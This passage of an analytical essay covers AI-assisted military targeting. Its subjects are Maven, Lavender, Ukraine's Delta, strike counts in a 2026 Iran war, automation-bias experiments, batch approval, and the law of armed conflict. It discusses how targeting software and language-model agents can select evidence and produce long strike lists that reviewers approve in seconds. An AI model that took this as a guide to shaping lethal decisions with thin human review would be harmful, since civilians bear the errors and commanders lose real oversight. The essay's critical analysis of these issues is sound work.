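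The American forces previously spread this work over many programs. Graham (2023), in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires*, lists some of the Army's. One would process intelligence to find targets, another would pair targets with weapons at headquarters above brigade level, and a third would do the pairing for brigades and below. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" systems across the military.

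Stanley demonstrated the software publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how the operator turns something on the map into a "detection" with three mouse clicks and moves it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including the best weapon or aircraft for the target. The operator picks one and sends it for action without leaving the program.

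In the demonstration, Maven did the pairing automatically, but how far commanders rely on that in war is less clear. A former senior defense official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, called the video an "extended Palantir commercial" and said that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior official on the difference between a platform that gives commanders a picture of the battlefield and one through which they command. With the first, staff find targets in Maven and then hand them to people for review, whereas with the second they would run the targeting itself from the platform. The official called the second "a big deal" that could happen in future.

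The claim that Maven lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000 predates the 2026 war. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University, reported it in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had adopted Maven, largely through exercises. The saving may well be real, since software can do a lot of copying, sorting and plotting, but the figure covers only the targeting cell, not the whole chain.

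Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Every regional and functional command was using it by March, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* (The Vanguard USA) reports that the Marine Corps extended access to units at all levels in October. Many of these users presumably have nothing to do with choosing targets. The Marines, for instance, also use a Maven application for routine situation reports.

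On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September. This status gives a program its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The Pentagon had already raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. On 22 September, Harper still described the change as ordered rather than completed.

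Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status mattered mainly as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance. She also worried about it, because she thought having very little structure was partly why Maven had grown so fast. The former official thought the most important question was whether Palantir would try to make Maven the one command platform on which all the others run, because that would lock the Pentagon in for a decade. A shared target format makes it easier for services to work together, but if a single company controls the software, changing supplier could mean rebuilding the connection between the two factories.

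During the Iran war, Central Command summarised intelligence with Claude, a language model that ran inside Maven, according to RTÉ, although the Pentagon had by then ordered its staff to phase Claude out in a dispute over permitted uses. Officials said that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. If one person can read 300 pages a day carefully, reading them all would take 20,000 people. Nobody would employ that many, so most of the pages would go unread without Maven, and people can check only a tiny sample of its output against the originals.

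Reading reports is part of the intelligence factory's work. It is less clear whether language models are also used in the fire factory, because the public accounts of Maven's attack proposals don't specify what kind of software generates them. The Pentagon offers staff newer models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a separate portal called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). An officer who asks a model there to summarise a document is not using a targeting system, though the summary could end up in a target file.

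### Allies and rivals

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland has since signed a separate national contract. Common software should make it easier for a Polish headquarters to exchange targets with a NATO one. But each country still has its own secrets and its own rules on what it may attack, so a target that appears on one ally's screen may rightly be missing from another's.

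Britain announced the *Digital Targeting Web* in May 2025 to bring a series of earlier projects under one programme, and planned to have it working by 2027. It is meant to connect any sensor with any decision-maker and any weapon, across all the services. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) call that kind of seamless connection "more a guiding vision than an operational reality", even after the advances in Ukraine and Iran, in their RUSI study *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*.

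Much of what they describe as missing concerns who makes decisions rather than software. Counter-terrorism gave European forces a planned operation every few weeks and perhaps several unplanned targets a day, whereas a large war could bring hundreds a day. Commanders would have to delegate decisions that they used to make themselves, but ministers reserve decisions on the most sensitive targets for themselves. The network therefore has to connect to a minister's office as well as to aircraft and guns, because a fast link to the guns is of little use while a strike awaits the minister's approval.

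The British team has apparently suggested that legal and ethical checks can speed up targeting. According to UK Defence Journal, the RUSI authors reply that checks can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. That is surely right for a single strike. The British view has some merit over a whole campaign, since clear rules written in advance could save hours of argument about each case. But the better rules would save those hours, and the check itself would still take time.

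Ukraine has built its connection during a war. Its *Delta* system is a digital map that combines drone video, satellite images and observers' reports from a very large number of contributors, so that units can see enemy positions that others have found. Units can act on what they see, often with their own drones. The people who find a target and those who attack it may therefore be sitting in the same cellar, in which case they avoid much of the problem of connecting the two factories.

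Delta also has an unusual loop in which strike results affect who receives weapons, whereas in an ordinary closed loop they create new targets. Under a bonus scheme that began in 2024, drone units submit video of their strikes, officials verify it, and the units earn points to spend on more drones and equipment. The results also influence target selection indirectly, because the government can raise the points for types of target it wants units to pursue. The scheme produces careful records of successful strikes but gives units much less reason to film misses.

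Russia's progress seems to lie more in organisation than in any one program. Kaushal, in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, another RUSI study, finds that Russia has made its wartime lessons in reconnaissance and targeting permanent, and expects this to help its forces more than particular weapons will. Russian officers concluded something close to this from the reconnaissance-strike complex, which they could not afford to build. The evidence on China is mostly about intentions. The US Defense Department's annual reports describe a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which a network uses AI to find weak points in an opponent's military system and directs strikes on them by several services. This concept doesn't show which of the four connections Chinese forces have working.

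### Where the queue forms

A better connection doesn't necessarily mean more strikes. Consider a hypothetical force that produces 150 targets a day, approves 60 and has enough aircraft and munitions to strike 80. It can strike only approved targets, so it strikes 60 a day. The other 90 files join a queue. After ten days, 900 files are waiting for approval, and a new one will wait 15 days (900 ÷ 60). By then, rockets stored in a workshop, for example, may have been moved, so an analyst has to check the file again, which leaves less time for new ones.

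The force now raises approval to 150 a day.

| Invented force, per day | Produced | Approved | Strikes possible | Output | Queue that grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 150 | 60 | 80 | 60 | Awaiting approval, by 90 |
| Faster approval | 150 | 150 | 80 | 80 | Awaiting a strike, by 70 |
| Faster approval and more weapons | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | None |

Approval has become two and a half times as fast, but output has risen by only a third because weapons are now the limit. Commanders with 70 spare approved targets every day will ask for more bombs. The original backlog of 900 files will also remain unless somebody deletes it, because the approvers are only keeping up with new files.

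It matters whether a force speeds up approval by shortening each review or by adding officers. If five officers each spend ten hours a day on approval, they have 50 minutes per file when there are 60 files and 20 minutes when there are 150. Keeping the reviews at 50 minutes would take eight more officers. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing them at 50 minutes each would take 250 officers working ten-hour shifts.

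Each kind of connection helps at a different stage. A shared database saves retyping and telephone calls between analysts and planners, and automatic pairing shortens the planning. Neither provides more bombs or more time for review. A closed loop can even lengthen the queue, because strikes reveal new targets. If every ten strikes reveal three, then 80 strikes a day add 24 files to the 150 that analysts already produce. Faster striking then puts more pressure on approval, which was the original bottleneck.

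Real staffs handle files by priority rather than in the order they arrive. A commander's hiding place may be attacked within the hour, while a minor store waits for weeks. An army can therefore truthfully publicize a strike that took six minutes while most of the files on its list are getting older. The former Israeli officer who told The Jerusalem Post that his forces hit half of 400 new targets on the same day did not say what happened to the other half.

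In September 2026, Stanley said the Iran war had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its munitions stock, according to ExecutiveGov. At the conference Harper covered, he said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of data but not at connecting its supply chain, and asked whether supplies could sustain the pace of such a war for months or years. If Maven recommends a missile without data on how many are left, the choice may suit today's target but leave too few missiles for next month's.

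### Counting targets in Iran

The United States began its part of the war, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Two days later, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Defense Department transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). He counted Israel's operations separately, as hundreds of flights against hundreds of targets. RTÉ's report attributed the scale of the strikes to AI.

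Caine gave a different explanation, calling the attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. He said that strikes in the first days had hit hundreds of "pre-planned targets". The US had spent 30 days moving aircraft, ships and munitions into position, and more than 100 aircraft took off in the first wave. Tollast and colleagues likewise attribute the scale to decades of accumulated data. AI may have helped to build or update the target list, but the first day shows only how many prepared targets the force could strike at once, not how quickly a new target could pass through the chain.

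The plan had been ready for some time, but new information determined when the opening attack began. Caine said that the daylight attack followed a "trigger event" that the Israelis carried out with help from American intelligence.

The later counts support this reading. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of American targets, which the command updated during the war. Israel National News reported an earlier figure from Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander.

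| Time since the start | American targets struck | Average per day since the previous count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Department of War |
| Just under 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | About 300 | Israel National News |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 450 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | Over 11,000 | About 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | Over 13,000 | About 220 | CENTCOM |

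The totals are rounded, so the daily averages are rough, but the first day was two to five times as busy as the average day in any later period. The rise in the second week may reflect the reinforcements that were still arriving and the control of the air that Caine reported. The later decline is harder to interpret, because American forces may have been running short of targets or munitions, or they may have needed fewer strikes.

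It is also unclear what counts as one "target". Cooper said that his forces had used more than 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, or about one each. That would fit a count in which every building on a base is a target. But Caine had said two days into the war that American forces had delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Caine was including things like cannon shells, or speaking loosely. Comparisons with earlier wars are uncertain for the same reason, since nobody has shown that planners in 1991 or 2003 defined a target in the same way.

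Ynetnews printed the figure of 15,000 targets in 15 days without a source, in an article about the Israeli army's software, where a reader could easily take it for an Israeli total. It almost certainly comes from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said on 13 March that the American and Israeli air forces had together struck more than 15,000 targets. L'Orient Today's *US, Israel hit more than 15,000 targets in Iran war, says Pentagon* (2026) reports his statement. The American count had been about 6,000 the day before, which leaves about 9,000 for Israel if both forces counted in the same way.

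According to UA.News, some officials also said that American forces had used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, roughly every target that Cooper counted in that time. If all strikes pass through Maven, officials can say it helped with all of them, including those against bases that analysts had known about for twenty years. The former Israeli officer's claim that 80 percent of strikes during the ground war in Lebanon were "AI-driven" may have a similar basis. The number of targets that analysts would have missed without the software would be more useful, but neither army has published it.

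Strikes on unplanned targets are a better test of the connection. NTD's *US Warplanes Struck 200 Short-Notice Targets in Iran, Hegseth Says* (2026) reports that on 31 March Hegseth announced 200 "dynamic strikes" overnight, in which American aircrews already in the air received a new target. American forces were then striking between 200 and 300 targets on an average day, so unplanned targets may have made up most of that night's strikes. Hegseth presumably chose a favourable night, so the figure may not be typical. He did not say how much time passed between the first detection of a target and the order to attack.

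## Human approval and the law

Armed forces that use targeting software usually answer criticism by saying that a person approves every strike. How much protection this approval gives depends on what the person has to decide and how much time and evidence they have.

### Four decisions, one signature

Approving the strike on the tyre workshop involves at least four decisions. The officer has to decide whether the workshop is a lawful target, which depends on how the armed group uses it. Somebody must judge whether the information is current, since the rockets may have been moved on Tuesday. The officer must then weigh the expected harm to the family upstairs against the military value of destroying forty rockets. The last decision is whether to strike now or wait until the family goes out.

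These four decisions require different knowledge. A lawyer can help with the first and third, but only someone who has watched the workshop knows when the family goes out. If one signature covers all four, a reader of the record can't tell which ones the officer considered.

A hypothetical team of ten reviewers, each working eight hours a day, has 4,800 minutes a day to review targets. The team can spend 48 minutes on each target at 100 targets a day, but less than five minutes at 1,000. The middle row below uses the rate at which Israel attacked targets in the first five weeks of the Gaza war.

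| Targets per day | Minutes per target | Minutes per decision, if the four take equal time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 12 |
| 430 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Reviewers could save time by concentrating on the difficult files. If they spent half an hour on each of the hardest 100 out of 1,000, they would have two minutes for each of the others. But the difficult files have to be identified before anyone reads them, and if software does this, a mistaken file with a high confidence score will get only two minutes of review.

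### The twenty-second claim

Lavender is an Israeli system that rates people as potential targets. One of the intelligence officers who told Abraham about it described spending about "20 seconds" on each person before authorising a bombing. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the officer used that time to check that the target was male. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. According to Meyer's summary, the officers explained that the list was very long and that most of the people on it were unimportant.

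Ten reviewers could get through the 37,000 names on the reported list in less than three working days at 20 seconds per name, but would need 370 working days at 48 minutes per name. Checking the target's sex catches some mistakes, for example if the software has attached a militant's record to his wife's phone, but it wouldn't catch the mistake if the phone were his brother's.

The IDF told The Guardian that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and that its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each one. The reply did not address the 20 seconds the officer described. Both accounts could be accurate, since the IDF set out the army's rules and the officer was describing personal practice.

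Mimran and Dahan argue that the officer's decision comes early in the process. The proposed target then goes to a target room, where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. On this account, the 20 seconds were one check among several. But the officer was talking about the time before authorising a bombing, which doesn't sound like an early stage. And a lawyer in the target room who reads that a Hamas operative lives on the third floor can ask whether the strike is proportionate, but may be unable to tell whether the man is an operative.

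Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that the reports of decisions made within seconds are probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. They cite only Dwoskin's newspaper investigation. Both explanations could be true, because a commander who accepts weaker evidence may well accept a shorter check.

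RUSI points out that outsiders can't fully verify such reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. The 20-second claim is credible testimony from someone who did the work, but it comes from one unnamed officer and concerns the early part of one war, so it would be wrong to treat it as an average for Israeli strikes.

### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to check the machine's recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept those recommendations without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

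Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used advice in a military task. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden. In most rounds they received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

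Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance on the software rather than error. Few participants were at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

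In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had also attended university and were no older than 25, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent, according to the study's statistical model.

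The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain these results, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

Skill may also explain part of the difference. Cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the practice rounds, while the public was right 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model controls for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The comparison is also less certain because the surveys were three years apart, and the public became much more familiar with AI in between.

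Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included nearly every easy round with AI advice. The 702 participants each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them. That would produce 1,560 trials, and the researchers counted 1,592. Many of the people who "rejected" correct advice may have already given the correct answer and kept it.

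Rejecting good advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, did not accept this.

In some ways, the aircraft test was easier than approving targets. A careful participant could find the answer in the picture within seconds, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. The cadets also had only ten aircraft to identify, with no backlog and no superior counting their output.

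Long experience with good software could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one program gets ten targets in 100 wrong, and an alert reviewer catches eight of them. A better program gets three wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only one. Two bad targets reach the fire factory in both cases.

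### When software chooses the evidence

Even an alert reviewer with 48 minutes can judge only the evidence in the file. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) therefore argues that agents based on language models could leave people little to decide at the final approval. Such an agent can plan a task, use other software to carry it out, examine the results and try again until it reaches the goal. Davidovic focuses mainly on agents that combine data from many sensors. She says it is unclear how much progress armed forces have made with them, though the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy proposes developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

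In one of her examples, a commander believes there is a hostage on one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which one. The agent might find that three cameras picked up a small patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and report the most likely truck. While searching, it could send a drone for another look, choose between conflicting sensor readings and use its record of earlier searches. With older software, somebody had to set the rules for these choices in advance, but the agent decides for itself what to look for, how much evidence is enough and when to consult a person.

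By the time the commander sees a truck marked on a screen, the agent has made most of the choices that led to that target. Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgement must help explain why a force struck this target and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor misled by a police officer. The officer reports that the suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but omits a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's choice of evidence is the main reason for the mistake.

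The comparison is a good one, but it also shows a limit to the argument, because the prosecutor was misled even though the police officer was human. Commanders have always depended on other people to select evidence, and an agent that omitted less than those people did would lead to fewer wrong decisions.

The case against agents is stronger on responsibility. An investigator can ask the officer why he left out the video, and a court can punish him. An agent's choice may depend on a long record of earlier observations, so it may treat two apparently identical cases differently. Davidovic points out that an observer might not be able to tell whether the agent had extra information or made a mistake.

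One reply is that people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test a system. For a program that looks for rocket stores, they could decide what evidence it may use and when it must stop for human review. They could test it on several hundred buildings whose contents they know. They would have weeks for this instead of minutes, and their decisions would apply to every later case. Davidovic accepts that diplomats increasingly count such work as human control. But she argues that an agent which keeps revising its plan can depart so far from anyone's intentions that neither the developers nor the commander can explain the outcome.

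The reply works fairly well for a narrow program, such as one that flags lorries in drone video, because the test cases resemble the real ones. It is less convincing for an agent that must respond to events its designers did not foresee. It also assumes that somebody does the testing properly. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced a hypothetical AI program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They found that guidance on human oversight was scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the main plans that program offices must write. The core rules also gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to handle declining performance.

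Davidovic wants more testing and fixed limits that no language model has to interpret. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. Her advice is to stop treating a human signature as the main safeguard when the person signing can't exercise real judgement.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict imposes duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use, but it sets no minimum time for approving an attack. These duties correspond closely to the four decisions about the workshop.

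The duty of *distinction* requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. The IDF also considers identified members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, to be lawful targets. On that view, a man's membership can make him a target while he is asleep at home, so a mistake about membership may lead to a civilian being killed. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's digital tools rely on faulty data and approximations, and that using them risks breaching this duty.

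Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take precautions, such as choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A related duty of constant care applies throughout military operations.

Whether a check is legally adequate depends largely on what was "feasible". When a squad is about to fire a missile at soldiers, six minutes of checking may be all that anyone can manage. The workshop will not move, however, and if reviewers have only five minutes for it, that is usually because the force has chosen to process 1,000 files with ten people. It could appoint more reviewers or approve fewer targets, so the lack of time is a weak excuse for not checking.

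Mimran and Dahan acknowledge that generating targets quickly with limited time for review may fall short of these duties. They think Israel's formal procedure seems to address the concern, because lawyers and other specialists check each target later. However, this depends on the quality of those checks, which also take time.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law sets no ratio. Whether a commander acted lawfully depends on the information available beforehand, not on the result, as the IDF stressed in its reply. A commander can therefore act lawfully and still kill a family whose presence nobody could reasonably have discovered. But commanders also have a duty to verify, so they cannot escape responsibility by failing to look.

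Proportionality also applies to each attack. A plan for 50 strikes might have an average estimate of two civilian deaths per strike, but one of the 50 could have an estimate of 40. An officer who sees only the average can't judge whether each strike is proportionate, as the law requires.

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also defines military objectives, sets out these rules most fully. Britain, Ukraine, Russia, China and nearly all of NATO's European members have joined it. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, binds these three countries instead. Distinction, verification, precautions and proportionality all have a basis in custom, so they apply to every force discussed here. Countries outside the treaty can more easily dispute its detailed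 wording.

Article 36 of the Protocol also requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal before they use it. It is disputed whether Article 36 is also customary law and therefore binds Israel. Mimran and Dahan believe that Gospel, Lavender, Fire Factory and Fire Weaver are new means of warfare that need this legal review. They also want a second authority to approve targets separately, and lawyers and other experts to examine every target.

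### Batch approval: a hard case

The United States defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Red Cross uses a similar definition. Software that only advises a person is called decision support. The distinction is clear at the extremes but harder to apply in between. For example, a program might find 200 targets overnight and assign each a weapon, an aircraft and a time. An officer with 20 minutes to review the plan might then open ten of the files, find nothing wrong and approve all 200.

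This can reasonably be called decision support, because no aircraft takes off until the officer agrees, she can remove any target from the list, and the aircrews can still abort. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats decision support and autonomous weapons separately because criticisms of one kind of system don't always apply to another. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes a similar distinction and says that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

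On the other hand, the officer had an average of six seconds per target and made no individual judgement about the 190 files she didn't open. Her sample of ten files is also a weak check. If ten of the 200 targets are wrong and she picks files at random, there is a 59 percent chance that she opens none of the wrong ones.

Small changes in the procedure can move the case across the border.

| What the officer does | Who or what selects each target | Likely classification |
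|---|---|---|
| Examines and approves every file | The officer, with advice from software | Decision support |
| Opens 10 files and approves all 200 | Formally the officer, but in practice mostly software | Decision support |
| Has 30 seconds to stop each strike, which otherwise goes ahead | Software | Autonomous weapon under human supervision |
| Approves attacks on any launcher in a valley until noon | Software, after the approval | Autonomous weapon |

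Batch approval is therefore decision support under the usual definitions, but that classification is of very little help in judging whether the strikes are lawful. The work that people did before six in the morning matters more. If analysts and lawyers had already examined all 200 targets, the officer was mainly approving a timetable, much as commanders did with the daily tasking order in 1991. If nobody had examined them, her signature doesn't replace that check, and the software has in effect chosen 190 of the targets.

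### American policy, the Red Cross and the UN talks

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve some types of autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Because it deals with weapon systems, it gives much less guidance on programs that only recommend targets.

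In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting the types of target and the area and duration of operation, and requiring that a person be able to intervene. If governments adopted these proposals, drones would be prohibited from recognising and attacking people by themselves. Software could still list people as targets for an officer to approve, so the ban would not cover a system such as Lavender.

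A group of government experts has been negotiating at the UN under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft is called the rolling text because the group keeps revising it. The May 2025 version, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The December 2025 version, quoted by Davidovic, says "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to ensure that the use of lethal autonomous weapons complies with international law. This wording is easier for governments to accept because it doesn't define what is appropriate. Some want a person to control the weapon during an attack, while others think judgement before deployment can be enough.

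The UN talks are also about autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on the draft might not cover the officer with 200 files. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, fits better because it covers military AI more generally. It calls for training to help people who use such systems, or approve their use, understand the systems' limits and avoid automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. But it isn't binding, and Meyer noted in April 2024 that Israel, Russia and China had not signed.

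### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon had a public dispute with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, about where to draw this line. American forces were using Anthropic's language model, Claude, to summarise intelligence. The Pentagon's January strategy called for contracts allowing any lawful use of AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a public statement on 26 February that the company would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons, which he described as weapons that take people entirely out of selecting and engaging targets.

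Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, though he did not object to them in principle and thought they might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either of the uses that worried Anthropic, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company said it would challenge this in court.

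If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limits on Claude than about how to use it. The Pentagon reasonably argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how its armed forces operate. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is likely to fail, and the law sets no specific reliability test for language models in weapons.

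Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have had little effect on the approval of targets even if the company had won the argument, because it applied only where no person took part in selecting and engaging them. Under that wording, Claude could still summarise the intelligence, rank the targets and prepare a list of 200 for an officer to sign. Davidovic objects to uses of this kind. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, and she writes that the war and the dispute revealed how widely the American military was using language models.

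## Errors and civilian harm

The number of wrong targets that reach the approving officer depends mostly on how the list was made. Listing people is difficult because most people aren't fighters, even in a town that an armed group controls. This means a program that rarely mistakes any one civilian for a fighter can still make that mistake with thousands of civilians.

### Rare fighters and long lists

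A hypothetical population of 1,000,000 includes 30,000 fighters and 970,000 civilians. A program that finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians would produce a list of 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. About 26 percent of the 36,700 people on the list would be civilians, although the program would classify 99 percent of civilians correctly.

If the program wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians, its list contains 48,500 civilians and the same 27,000 fighters, so 64 percent of the people on it are civilians. A developer could still truthfully advertise that the program clears 95 percent of civilians.

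The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of fighters in the population, which is 3 percent here. Suppose the army runs the first program on 1,000 men at a training camp, half of them fighters. The program lists 450 fighters and five others, so only about 1 percent of the names are wrong. A good result at the camp is therefore a poor guide to how the program will do in a city.

Analysts can raise the base rate by narrowing the search. If they consider only 300,000 adult men, including all 30,000 fighters, the first program lists 2,700 wrong names instead of 9,700, and the share of errors falls to 9 percent. Both figures are probably too low, because civilian men resemble fighters more than other civilians do, so the program would wrongly flag more than 1 percent of them.

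### Lavender's one in ten

According to press reports, about 10 percent of the people Lavender flagged were flagged by mistake. On the reported list of 37,000, that would be 3,700 people. The 10 percent is a share of the list, whereas the 1 and 5 percent in the example are shares of the civilian population. Gaza has about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that Lavender wrongly flagged about 0.16 percent of the people who were not militants. Any program that learns from phone records and social connections would have difficulty achieving a rate that low.

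The figure comes from a check early in the war in which, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was correct for about 90 percent of them. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of the system. A sample of that size gives a reasonable estimate. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

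It is less clear what the staff counted as an error. They reportedly checked whether each person was affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police, so a policeman outside the military wing could have been counted as a correct identification. The staff may also have relied on the same intelligence as the program, in which case a false report about someone would have caused the same error in both. Officers later moved the cut-off, and the sample may not represent the names they added. The 10 percent error rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

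According to an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, which studies the law of war, the figure means that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The IDF does not accept the premise, because it denies that Lavender is a list of people to attack.

The reported mistakes put some people at much higher risk than others. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

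### Three checks in a row

To attack a person, a force must identify the right person, know where he is and know who else is there. If each of these three judgements is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In 1,000 attacks, about 270 would involve at least one mistake. The director of DARPA worried that probabilities would multiply in the same way in Assault Breaker, although a failure there usually meant that a missile missed a tank.

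The three mistakes harm different people. If the identity is wrong, the attack kills a man who is not a fighter. If the location is wrong, it kills whoever is in the house instead of the intended target. If the civilian count is wrong, the attack may kill the fighter and many more of his neighbours than the commander accepted.

Real errors are seldom independent. When a fighter gives his phone to his brother, an attacker tracking the phone can get both the man and the house wrong. If all three errors always occurred together, 90 percent of attacks would be free of them, compared with 70 percent if they never overlapped. Overlap reduces the number of faulty attacks but makes checking harder, because the evidence on location seems to confirm the evidence on identity.

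Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army sometimes bombed a home in Gaza at night when the target was elsewhere, because officers had not verified in real time that he was there. They also said that automated software miscounted the civilians inside. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* cites a New York Times finding that the army used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians.

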